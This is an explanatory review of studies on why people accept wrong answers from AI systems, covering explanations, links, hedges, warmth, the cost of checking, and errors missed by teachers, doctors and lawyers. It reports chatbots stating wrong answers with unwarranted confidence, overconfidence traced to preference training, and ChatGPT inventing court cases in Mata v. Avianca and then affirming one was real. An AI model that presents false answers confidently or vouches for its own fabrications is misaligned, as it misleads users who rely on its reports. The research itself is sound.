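Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, while 45 opened at least one on every question that had links. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open them and about 20% for those without links. Participants chose whether to click, so the links may not account for the whole difference.

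Links can also make a wrong answer look better supported than it is. Participants rated how well justified each of Theta's answers was, from 1 to 7. Wrong answers without an explanation averaged 2.8 without links and 3.9 with them, although the linked pages would usually have given the answer little support. People who didn't open the links rated wrong answers 4.9 on average, compared with 4.1 for people who did. Several participants wrote that simply having links made an answer more credible.

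Whether links do more good than harm therefore depends on how many people open them and what they find. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation of AI search engines, which found that responses often contained inaccurate sources and statements that the sources didn't support. Links like those would lead fewer readers to a correction but could still make the answer look credible.

### Contradictions

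Some of Theta's explanations contradicted the answers they were meant to support. One wrong answer was that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes the share about half. Another was that the skin has a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but the explanation gave figures of 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

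People accepted 83.3% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations and 69.7% of those with contradictory ones. So some readers noticed the contradictions, but most of the time people accepted an answer even though its explanation undermined it.

The evidence for this effect is weaker than for explanations and links, because the researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random. ChatGPT happened to produce them in the explanations for three of the twelve wrong answers, and people might have been more sceptical of those answers for other reasons. In the comments, though, 19 participants said they had disagreed with Theta because it contradicted itself. The contradictions were easy to spot, since each explanation was under 180 words and required no specialist knowledge. A contradiction in a long legal or medical answer would probably have less effect.

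### Expressions of doubt

In 2023, most chatbots seldom used a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" to warn people about a doubtful answer. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from the GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude families. When simply asked for an answer, the models expressed certainty or doubt in only 5% of their replies. When asked to include such an expression, they did so in 65%, but most of them used confident expressions more often than doubtful ones. The confident answers were right 53% of the time and the doubtful ones 32%, so the wording gave some indication of accuracy, but nearly half of the confident answers were wrong.

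People seem to treat an answer without a hedge as a confident one. In a game about obscure capital cities, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people only the opening words of a reply, such as "I think it's", and had them choose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time, whether the opening was confident or a plain statement such as "The answer is". When the opening expressed doubt, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time.

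In another version of the game, people saw full answers and learned after each one whether they had decided well. Five confidently worded wrong answers among the first 20 questions lowered people's scores, and the scores stayed lower in later rounds, when how confident the wording was again matched whether the answers were correct.

Hedges have a smaller effect when people can see the answer and do their own research. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions using any source they liked. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on half of the questions. One of these three groups saw no hedges. For the other two, a randomly chosen half of the answers opened with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure,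 but it seems to me") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

| Group | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI | 58.4%, by coincidence | 74.2% |

Only the first-person hedges produced a statistically clear difference from the group without hedges, and the paper concludes that they work better than impersonal ones. But within the group that saw impersonal hedges, people agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones. In the first-person group, the drop was smaller, from 79.5% to 73.4%, and could have been due to chance.

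People in the first-person group seem to have become warier of the system in general. They agreed less often even with its unhedged answers, and they were less willing to use it in future (2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.25 in the group without hedges). In the first-person group, 21% attributed the doubt to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7% in the impersonal group. The impersonal group more often blamed a hard question or conflicting information. Impersonal hedges may therefore make people cautious about particular answers, while first-person hedges also lower their opinion of the system.

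The hedges helped even though they were placed at random and carried no information about which answers were wrong. Part of the reason is that people were accepting too many answers from a system that was wrong half the time, so any added caution was useful. Hedges also led some people to look for better evidence. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones.

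Hedges should help more if they appear mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect by reanalysing their second experiment, in which different people saw the same question answered with low, medium or high stated certainty. When they kept only the ratings for which the stated certainty matched the model's internal confidence, both the calibration gap and the discrimination gap shrank. However, no participant used a chatbot whose hedges were reliable throughout.

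Matching the hedges to the model's confidence didn't lead people to answer more questions correctly. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answer was right 39% of the time. Most of them didn't know the subject well enough to improve on the model's answer, even when they had good reason to doubt it.

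Zhou and colleagues also traced part of the models' overconfidence to training on human preferences, in which the people comparing answers tended to mark down expressions of doubt. Their measurements date from June to November 2023, and later models may hedge more or less often, or in better-chosen places. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) presents a dataset of expressions of uncertainty for studying how models convey confidence in words. For each question, a language model wrote 50 versions of the correct answer, ranging from high confidence to a refusal to reply, for people to annotate.

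### Warmth and companionship

A chatbot's friendliness can affect whether people accept its answers, even though it has no bearing on whether those answers are right. In an experiment with factual questions, Yazan and colleagues randomly assigned participants to a warm or a neutral chatbot. Those with the warm chatbot agreed more often with its wrong answers. All participants could check other sources, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Whether they checked depended mainly on their existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, and much less on the answer in front of them.

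Yazan and colleagues say that warmth influences people indirectly and subconsciously. Because participants were randomly assigned, the chatbot's style probably caused the extra agreement, but agreement alone can't show whether people were aware of being influenced. The earlier findings the paper cites are mixed. In a 2024 study, warmth did not make people more willing to accept a chatbot, but in a 2025 study, people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse.

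People also pick up ideas about chatbots before they use one, for example from advertising and news. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, tested the effect of such messages with three videos, each under five minutes. One presented language models as machines, one as tools and one as companions, but all three had the same narrator and much of the same content. In the first study, 470 people watched one video or none, then rated how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things or feeling tired.

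The companion video led people to attribute more of these capacities to language models. The machine and tool videos did not, but they did affect how much people trusted the models' output and how they felt about the models. A second study, with 604 people, found the same results nine months later and added a task in which participants looked up facts with a language model's help.

The paper calls the effects on reliance nuanced and highlights one: the machine video made people less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers. So a message can make chatbots seem more human without necessarily making people rely on them more. Thinking of a chatbot as a machine may help people act on visible errors in its answers, but it can't help them with a wrong answer that is consistent and well written.

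### Which cues track correctness

A cue helps people judge an answer only if it affects their acceptance of right and wrong answers differently. The table shows how much acceptance changed when researchers added explanations, links or hedges. The first two rows come from the experiment with Theta and the last two from the medical experiment, so the sizes of the changes aren't strictly comparable across the two experiments.

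| Added to the answer | Change in acceptance of right answers | Change in acceptance of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | +9 points | +7 points |
| Links | +4 points | −8 points |
| First-person hedge | −3 points | −8 points |
| Impersonal hedge | −12 points | −15 points |

Explanations mostly made people more likely to believe an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Longer answers had the same effect in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, and a warm tone doesn't help a reader tell whether an answer is correct. Links were the only addition that led people to accept correct answers more often and wrong answers less often, which is to be expected when the linked pages are accurate. But people can misuse even good links. One participant in the medical experiment assumed that the AI was right whenever the title of a link agreed with it.

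The hedges in the medical experiment were placed at random, so they didn't indicate which answers were more likely to be wrong. They made readers more careful in general, but also somewhat less likely to accept right answers. Hedges that reflected the model's internal confidence would help readers decide which answers to check first.

Contradictions are the most reliable of these warning signs, but they are uncommon. Of the 24 explanations written for Theta, 12 supported right answers and 12 supported wrong ones. Only three contained a contradiction, and all three supported wrong answers, so a reader who spotted one could safely reject the answer. But 9 of the other 21 explanations also supported wrong answers, so finding no contradiction lowered the chance of error only from 50% to 43%.

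## Why do people not check?

Checking an AI's answer takes time, and most checks find nothing wrong, so skipping them may be sensible. People may also have come to trust the AI too much, or feel sure of an answer simply because it is in front of them. These explanations can all be true at once, but they need different remedies. For example, making checks easier will do little for someone who sees no reason to check.

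### When a check is worth the trouble

A check is worthwhile when the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

p × d × L > c

Checking is worthwhile if p × d × L > c, where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, d is the chance that a check finds the error, L is the loss if the error goes through, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose a check finds half of all errors, an error costs $100, and a check takes $2 worth of time. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 4% of answers are wrong, since 0.04 × 0.5 × $100 = $2. The formula assumes that people fix every error they find and never change a right answer to a wrong one. If either assumption sometimes fails, the threshold is higher.

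A more accurate model can bring the error rate below that threshold. The table covers 1,000 answers and assumes the user checks all of them when checking is worthwhile and none when it isn't.

| Share of answers wrong | What the user does | Errors that get through | Cost of checks and errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Checks all | 50 | $7,000 |
| 5% | Checks all | 25 | $4,500 |
| 3% | Checks none | 30 | $3,000 |
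| 1% | Checks none | 10 | $1,000 |

When the error rate falls from 5% to 3%, the user stops checking, and the number of errors that get through rises from 25 to 30. The user is still $1,500 better off, because they save $2,000 on checks and lose only $500 more to errors. But other people harmed by the errors don't benefit from the time saved.

The person who decides whether to check often bears only part of the loss from a wrong answer. An employee who would bear $20 of the $100 has no financial reason to check until more than 20% of the answers are wrong. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* cites a March 2026 paper in which the main reason service workers didn't validate AI-generated content was that nobody was paying attention to the errors. Axios also notes that double-checking can use up the hours an AI tool saves.

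If an error would cost $10,000, the same $2 check is worth making even when only 1 answer in 2,000 is wrong. By this formula, it can be reasonable never to check a chatbot's film recommendations, but the attorneys in *Mata v. Avianca* should have checked the answers they got.

### Testing the account with mazes

If people weigh costs and benefits in this way, they should accept fewer wrong answers when checking is easier or a right answer is worth more. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, and a simulated AI suggested one. In most of the experiments, its suggestions were right 80% of the time. The mazes came in three sizes, from 10 × 10 squares to 50 × 50.

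Some participants saw only the AI's suggested exit, while others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could find the mistake without solving the maze.

People who saw only the suggestion accepted more wrong ones in medium mazes than in small mazes. The highlighted route made no measurable difference in small or medium mazes, but it reduced overreliance in the largest ones, where it saved the most work. When the researchers instead wrote the route out as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted more wrong suggestions than with the highlighted route, and about as many as with no explanation. In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion.

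As expected, people also accepted fewer wrong suggestions in the largest mazes when a right answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent.

The last experiment measured how many credits people would give up for an explanation. Participants chose between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits for solving it with an explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the lower offer after each choice to find the amount at which people valued the two options equally. People gave up about 19 more credits for the highlighted route than for written directions, and about 17 more for the highlighted route in a medium maze than in a small one.

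Together, these results are good evidence that people respond to how much effort checking takes and to the reward for being right. Vasconcelos and colleagues also call overreliance a strategic choice, which is harder to show. In a 50 × 50 maze, some participants may have tried to check the suggestion, failed, and accepted it. They would look just like people who never tried. The researchers also predicted from their framework that highlighting would help in medium mazes, and it didn't. They suggest that those mazes weren't hard enough, but people in the last experiment were willing to pay more for highlighting in medium mazes than in small ones.

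A highlighted route is also unusually easy to check, because it shows every step. A chatbot's explanation is normally an argument, which can take as much work to check as answering the question. The cost-benefit account can therefore explain why such explanations don't reduce overreliance. But they often increase it, as they did in the experiment with the fictional chatbot Theta. The account can explain this only if the explanations also make people think the answer is more likely to be right.

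The puzzle experiments by Shaw and Nave only partly fit the account. Payment and feedback made people reject more wrong answers, as the account predicts, but a time limit did not make them accept more, even though it made checking harder.

### How experience lowers vigilance

Users rarely know how often an AI is wrong, so they have to judge from experience, and they count the errors they miss as right answers. Suppose a model is wrong 6% of the time and a user's checks find half of the errors. The user sees an error rate of 3%. With the figures in the earlier example, they would conclude that checking isn't worthwhile, although at the true rate it is. Luck can mislead users further, since about 54% of those who check 20 of this model's answers will find no errors.

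Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, studied how a month of reliable chatbot help affects people's own judgement. In this MIT Media Lab study, presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI 2026, 67 people completed three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session, they judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot that searched the web and argued for the correct verdict, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new items alone. The researchers had left out items that the chatbot misclassified in testing, so participants had good reason to trust it.

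Using the chatbot raised people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points. When they judged new items alone afterwards, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first. The decline was almost entirely on fake items, whereas boredom and guessing would probably have made them worse at recognising real items too.

The study can't establish that this decline reflects falling vigilance, though it looks that way. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people used the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, which could be chance. Rani and colleagues say the larger decline may partly reflect tiredness or a brief dependence on the chatbot just after using it. They also had no comparison group that did the same tasks without AI. The university's summary, MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, describes the larger decline as a fall from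 performance before the study started, but both figures come from items that people judged after talking to the chatbot.

The researchers also compared what participants wrote about the chatbot in the first and last sessions. They classed 14 of the 67, about a fifth, as "dependency developers", who had moved from relying on themselves to passively accepting guidance. One wrote that the chatbot had checked the sources, "so I was fairly passive in this process". But the paper also quotes this participant's remark as an example of the "growing skeptics", who became more critical of the AI. The one-fifth figure is therefore a weak basis for estimating how many people become dependent.

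In the conversations, people expressed agreement with the chatbot more often over time, from 20.9% in the first session to 28.5% in the last, but they questioned it no less often at the end than at the beginning (15.6% compared with 12.8%). It is reasonable to agree more with a chatbot that is nearly always right, though people may also become less alert when they have to judge something without it.

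### Feeling sure enough to answer

Before answering a question, people judge whether they know enough to answer it, which is a form of metacognition. Marcoccia and colleagues found that participants almost stopped saying "I don't know" when they had a chatbot, and suggest that AI may change how confident people need to be before they answer. If so, having an answer available makes people willing to respond when they would otherwise have been too unsure.

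Another possibility is that the threshold stays the same and the AI raises people's confidence above it. Someone who answers only when at least 40% sure will decline at 30% but answer if a chatbot makes them 76% sure. *It's Time to Opt Out* (Ackerman, 2026) gives some support for this. It reports three experiments in which 596 people solved problems and answered general knowledge questions. How often people opted out depended on the task and the individual, but the confidence level at which they opted out stayed stable, even when the incentives changed. However, Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 1996 paper by Asher Koriat and Morris Goldsmith as evidence that people demand more confidence when errors have worse consequences.

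The film experiments can't settle this question. Only one of them recorded confidence, and in it people with AI declined too few questions to show how confident they needed to be before answering.

That experiment does show how much damage misplaced confidence can do by itself. When money was at stake, a right answer earned as much as a wrong one cost, so answering made sense for anyone more than 50% sure. People with AI were 73.5% sure on average. Most of their answers were wrong, but the prospect of losing money doesn't show people that they are wrong, so they had little reason to decline.

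Payment also raised the average confidence of people without AI from 29.6 to 37.7, perhaps because they thought harder about the questions. It did not measurably change the confidence of people with AI.

Using AI doesn't seem to damage people's general ability to tell what they know. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) measured how well people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones on a final test. The group that had used an AI assistant without added feedback scored 0.70 and the group without AI scored 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. There were no significant differences between the study's five groups. The problem may therefore be specific to answers that an AI supplies, which people can find convincing without knowing anything about the subject.

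### Is AI a third system of thought?

Shaw and Nave propose a broader explanation called Tri-System Theory. Many psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2), an idea Daniel Kahneman made famous. The new theory adds System 3, reasoning that happens outside the brain, in an AI system.

The theory distinguishes offloading a task from surrendering a judgement. When people offload, they hand over part of the work but keep thinking about the problem, like someone who uses a calculator while planning a budget. When they surrender, they adopt the AI's conclusion as their own without evaluating it. Someone who offloads and someone who surrenders can ask a chatbot the same question and write down the same answer.

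Shaw and Nave argue that surrender goes beyond automation bias, which they describe as specific errors in response to automated tools. They see surrender as a wider disposition to depend on AI for judgement, and say it can be sensible when the AI is statistically better than the person.

Critics say cognitive surrender is an old phenomenon under a new name. In *Before You Think*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) compare it to accepting a doctor's diagnosis without following the reasoning. They expect that a confident human adviser would have produced much the same results in the puzzle experiments, although they haven't tested this. They also argue that the theory is inconsistent because it treats AI as one of the systems of a person's own mind, while people surrender to something outside themselves.

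These critics have a rival theory to defend. Massimo Chiriatti, one of the paper's four authors, introduced the idea of "System 0", meaning AI that selects and arranges information before a person starts to think about it, such as the AI summary above search results or the route in a navigation app. This idea suggests that people may also fail to check because they don't notice there is a judgement to check. A driver who sees the suggested route simply as the way to go hasn't considered whether to accept it. The puzzle experiments couldn't detect this, because participants knew when they were consulting a chatbot.

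The evidence for System 0 also has simpler explanations. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Vicente and Matute, in which people made simulated medical diagnoses with help from a biased AI and kept making its errors after it was removed. They take this as a sign that the AI had changed how participants think, but participants may just have learned a wrong rule from bad examples. But they also cite findings by Glickman and Sharot that AI amplifies people's biases more than other people do. If so, a human adviser might not produce the same results as a chatbot.

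The distinction between offloading and surrender is useful, but the puzzle experiments didn't measure it directly. So far, older ideas explain the results about as well as Tri-System Theory does. Automation bias would also lead people to follow wrong answers, and effort-saving would explain why payment and feedback made them more careful. Tri-System Theory has more distinctive implications, for example that people who surrender will give shorter justifications and may come to believe the AI's reasoning is their own. Researchers could test these by asking participants to explain their answers and say where the answers came from.

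### Who checks less?

In the first puzzle experiment, participants whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer after consulting the chatbot. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on a two-minute test of fluid intelligence had about a quarter of the odds. The cost-benefit account predicts the lower odds, since checking takes less effort and is more likely to succeed for someone who is good at puzzles.

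People who scored higher on need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking, consulted the chatbot less and were more accurate on puzzles where it was wrong. But once they had consulted it, they were not measurably more likely to reject a wrong answer, so their advantage may have come mainly from working on the puzzle themselves. In the largest mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues found no sign that need for cognition changed how much the highlighted route helped. They suggest that those mazes were so hard that even people who like thinking relied on the AI.

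In 2025, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft published a survey of 319 knowledge workers who used generative AI in their jobs. Those who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more. The survey relies on self-reports and can't show that trust caused workers to check less. Some may have trusted the AI most on routine tasks where it had worked well before and checking would seldom have been worth the time.

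## Do experts catch the errors?

Experts catch more of an AI's errors than beginners do, but they still miss many. In one experiment, teachers only partly corrected a marking error, even though a list in front of them showed which answers were right. Experts also make the opposite mistake of ignoring advice that is better than their own judgement.

### Teachers and a wrong mark

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested 1,339 practising teachers in Greece, who had about 20 years' experience on average. Each teacher saw one student's exercise in their own subject, with five answers, a list showing which were right or wrong, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The suggested mark was always wrong, because the exercise had either four right answers and deserved 8, or one right answer and deserved 2. The researchers randomly attributed the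 suggested mark to a colleague or to an algorithmic grading system.

The teachers then gave their own mark. The researchers measured its distance from the fair one, in either direction:

grading fairness gap = |teacher's mark − fair mark|

A teacher who copied the suggestion had a gap of 3, and a teacher who corrected it fully had a gap of 0.

| Suggested mark of 5 | Average gap, "colleague" | Average gap, "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
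|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers corrected a harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI. The paper reports a gap 22% larger, calculated by dividing the adjusted difference by the average gap for a colleague's mark. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. With or without the adjustment, the label changed the average mark by less than a point.

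With lenient marks, the label made no measurable difference. The confidence interval includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, but the label's effect differed significantly between the two scenarios when the researchers analysed them together.

The gaps were large under both labels, considering that the teachers only had to count the right answers. Some of this was deliberate. In their comments, some teachers wrote that they consider illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances when marking, and a teacher might think 2 out of 10 too discouraging. But teachers with such habits were equally likely to see either label, so the habits can't explain the label's effect.

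On a scale from −5 to +5, the teachers' average willingness to let AI grade was −1.03, and they rated the ethical acceptability of AI grading at −1.33. In an interview for *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026), Megalokonomou said, "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant."

It is less clear why teachers deferred to a harsh AI. Goulas and colleagues suggest that severity makes a grader look competent, and they attribute about 73% of the label's effect to perceived ability. But they also report that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. Teachers gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so some may have been justifying their choice.

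The effect of the AI label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. The confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap with those of their counterparts, so the comparison doesn't establish that younger teachers, for example, are worse at correcting AI. It also gives no sign that a higher degree or confidence with technology protects against the effect.

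### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomized trial of physicians who receive wrong advice from ChatGPT, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 participants, all from Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and were free to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

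Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the diagnoses and the reasoning. Participants averaged 84.9% with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

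These averages include the three cases where both groups saw the same advice. If the errors had no effect on those cases, the average loss on the altered cases was about twice as large, at around 28 points for the overall score and 37 for the first-choice diagnosis.

The trial does not show whether the physicians would have done better without ChatGPT, because it had no group without it. A physician who ignored the chatbot in an altered case would also have scored lower than one who had correct advice to read. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it. The 14-point difference is therefore the effect of receiving wrong advice instead of right advice, and physicians being misled may explain only part of it. All the participants had taken the course, so the trial also can't show whether it helped.

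Experience seems to help. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. The radiologists saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

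| Radiologists | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, the three groups of radiologists did about equally well. When it was wrong, the most experienced group was right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still misread over half of the mammograms. The suggestions contained no written argument, so a fluent explanation can't account for the errors.

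Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result for doctors in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. In their study, 153 primary care physicians diagnosed skin diseases from photographs using AI suggestions, which came alone or with one of three kinds of explanation, including a written one from a language model. The paper concludes that experienced physicians were resilient and benefited whether the AI was right or wrong.

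A simpler reason why wrong advice barely lowered the physicians' accuracy is that it was already low. Without AI, their first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. Even if wrong advice had misled every one of them, their accuracy could have fallen by only 11.5 percentage points, so a stable average is weak evidence that they rejected the AI's errors.

A comparison with medical students is more informative, because 320 of them did the same task. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, reports that the students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than experienced doctors did, and that doctors deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before making their own diagnosis.

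### Doctors who ignore good advice

The physicians in the skin study would have scored much higher if they had copied the AI's suggestion every time. With its help, their first-choice diagnoses were right about 33% of the time, an increase of 21.5 percentage points. The researchers had selected the cases so that the AI would be right on about 79% of them.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024; summarised in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*) reports a similar gap in a trial from late 2023. Fifty physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases, either with conventional resources alone or with a language model as well. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model by itself scored 16 points higher than the group with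 conventional resources, so physicians with access to it gained at most a small part of the possible improvement.

These physicians had to come up with their own questions for the model, so some may have asked poor questions rather than rejected good answers. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 did modestly improve physicians' work on patient care tasks where information arrived in stages.

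*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which professional radiologists also gave AI predictions too little weight. On average, background information about the patient improved their performance, but the AI predictions did not. The radiologists treated their own reading and the AI's prediction as independent evidence, even though the same ambiguous shadow on a scan can mislead both. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated tests.

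The same behaviour can make doctors look too trusting in one trial and too sceptical in another. A doctor who follows the AI in 60% of disagreements, whether or not it is right, will accept bad advice in a trial with planted errors and reject good advice in a trial with a highly accurate AI.

Evidence from real clinics is harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial that compared notes from doctors who had the chatbot's help with notes from doctors who didn't. A classifier distinguished the two sets no better than chance. The researchers take this as strong evidence that doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's text. But if the chatbot's assessments were close to what the doctors would have written anyway, copying would be hard to detect. The comparison also doesn't show whether doctors caught the chatbot's mistakes.

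### Patients and the public

People without medical training are easier to mislead. Xu and colleagues also asked 623 members of the public to judge whether photographs of skin showed melanoma, a dangerous cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with help from an AI that was right on 10 of them. Some answered alone before seeing the AI's answer, while others saw it from the start. Overall, the AI raised accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%.

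When the AI was right, its prediction raised accuracy by 13.4 points if it came with a language model's written explanation, and by 8.6 if it came with only a confidence score. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 points with the explanation and 14.6 without it. One explanation for a wrong diagnosis of melanoma was that "The shape of one half does not match the other half". The mole was abnormal but harmless, and a reader without training had no way to know that an uneven shape isn't enough to diagnose melanoma.

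These figures also show how accurate an AI must be for people to benefit from it on average. With language-model explanations, the gains outweigh the losses if it is right more often than

21.1 ÷ (13.4 + 21.1) ≈ 61%

of the time. Without explanations, the threshold is about 63%. The explanations therefore made each wrong answer more harmful but hardly changed how accurate the AI had to be, provided people would respond in the same way to an AI with a different error rate. The calculation also treats a missed melanoma as no worse than a false alarm, which no patient would accept.

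Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the people who did worst without AI deferred to it most. Following an AI that was right five times out of six was sensible for them on average, but they were also the least able to recognise when it was wrong.

In this experiment, the researchers supplied the photograph and the AI's answer, so participants only had to judge the answer. People who consult a chatbot about their health also have to describe the problem. If they leave out an important symptom, they may get an answer that is reasonable for an incomplete description, and being sceptical of its wording will not reveal the missing symptom.

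Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which members of the public used language models to work through ten medical scenarios, identifying the condition and deciding what to do about it. They did worse than the same models did alone, and no better than people who used their ordinary resources. Final accuracy alone can't show where a user went wrong. Clearer warnings about errors wouldn't help a user who leaves out a symptom, or one who gives a full description, receives the right diagnosis and passes over it.

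Even a correct diagnosis may not help people decide what to do. *An AI-powered dermatology program led to more confident, accurate diagnoses* (Lutton, 2026) describes a randomized study in which people tried to identify skin conditions from photographs. Those with an AI tool were right 22.8% of the time, compared with 7.9% for those who used standard methods, but they didn't understand the next steps in care any better.

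### Lawyers and invented cases

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit against the airline, Roberto Mata's attorneys cited six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The attorneys had a professional duty to check their sources, but the airline's lawyers were the ones who reported that they could not find the decisions. One of Mata's attorneys had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered that it was. In June 2023 the judge fined the attorneys and their firm $5,000 and criticised them for standing by the cases after others had questioned whether they existed.

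The attorney tried to check ChatGPT's output by asking ChatGPT, which was the source of the error. Participants in the moon survival task did the same when they raised their doubts only with the chatbot that had given them wrong information. The attorney could have settled the matter by searching a legal database, where an invented case would not appear.

Courts in several jurisdictions have since sanctioned attorneys for citing legal authorities that an AI invented. Blanchard and colleagues note that the courts faulted the attorneys for failing to verify their citations and did not accept the tool's error as an excuse. The law has been more lenient towards customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

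Sanctions don't reveal how often lawyers miss invented citations. An invented citation becomes public only when an opponent or a judge notices it, so sanctions exclude those that lawyers remove from their drafts and those that everyone overlooks. A growing number of sanctions could mean that lawyers have become less careful, that more of them use AI, or that courts have become better at spotting the errors.

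### What kind of expertise helps

The best-supported protection against accepting wrong answers is knowing the subject well enough to reach an answer independently, though most of the evidence is indirect. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than their colleagues did, and practising physicians resisted them better than students. Both studies compared people who already differed in experience, and experienced professionals may also differ in other ways, such as being more willing to disagree.

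Being a professional does little to help people catch an AI's errors when their knowledge doesn't bear on the question. DHInsights, a trade publication, describes experiments by Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues in which doctors judged how well a treatment worked for patients whom an AI had classified by their sensitivity to it. In one experiment, patients healed just as often without the treatment, but the doctors didn't notice. They did no better than members of the public in an earlier study. If the doctors had never come across the treatment before, their training gave them nothing to check the AI's classification against.

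Knowing how to check helps only if people do it. The attorneys in *Mata v. Avianca* could have looked up the cases, and the Greek teachers could have counted the right answers. Many of the teachers seem to have adjusted the suggested mark instead of starting again from the student's work.

The benefit of more time is the least certain, because none of these experiments varied how long experts had. In the puzzle experiments, a time limit did not make people accept more wrong answers, but it made them worse at finding the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. Extra time would probably help a doctor or lawyer who already suspects an error and needs to look something up, but it would help the teachers less, because their check took seconds.

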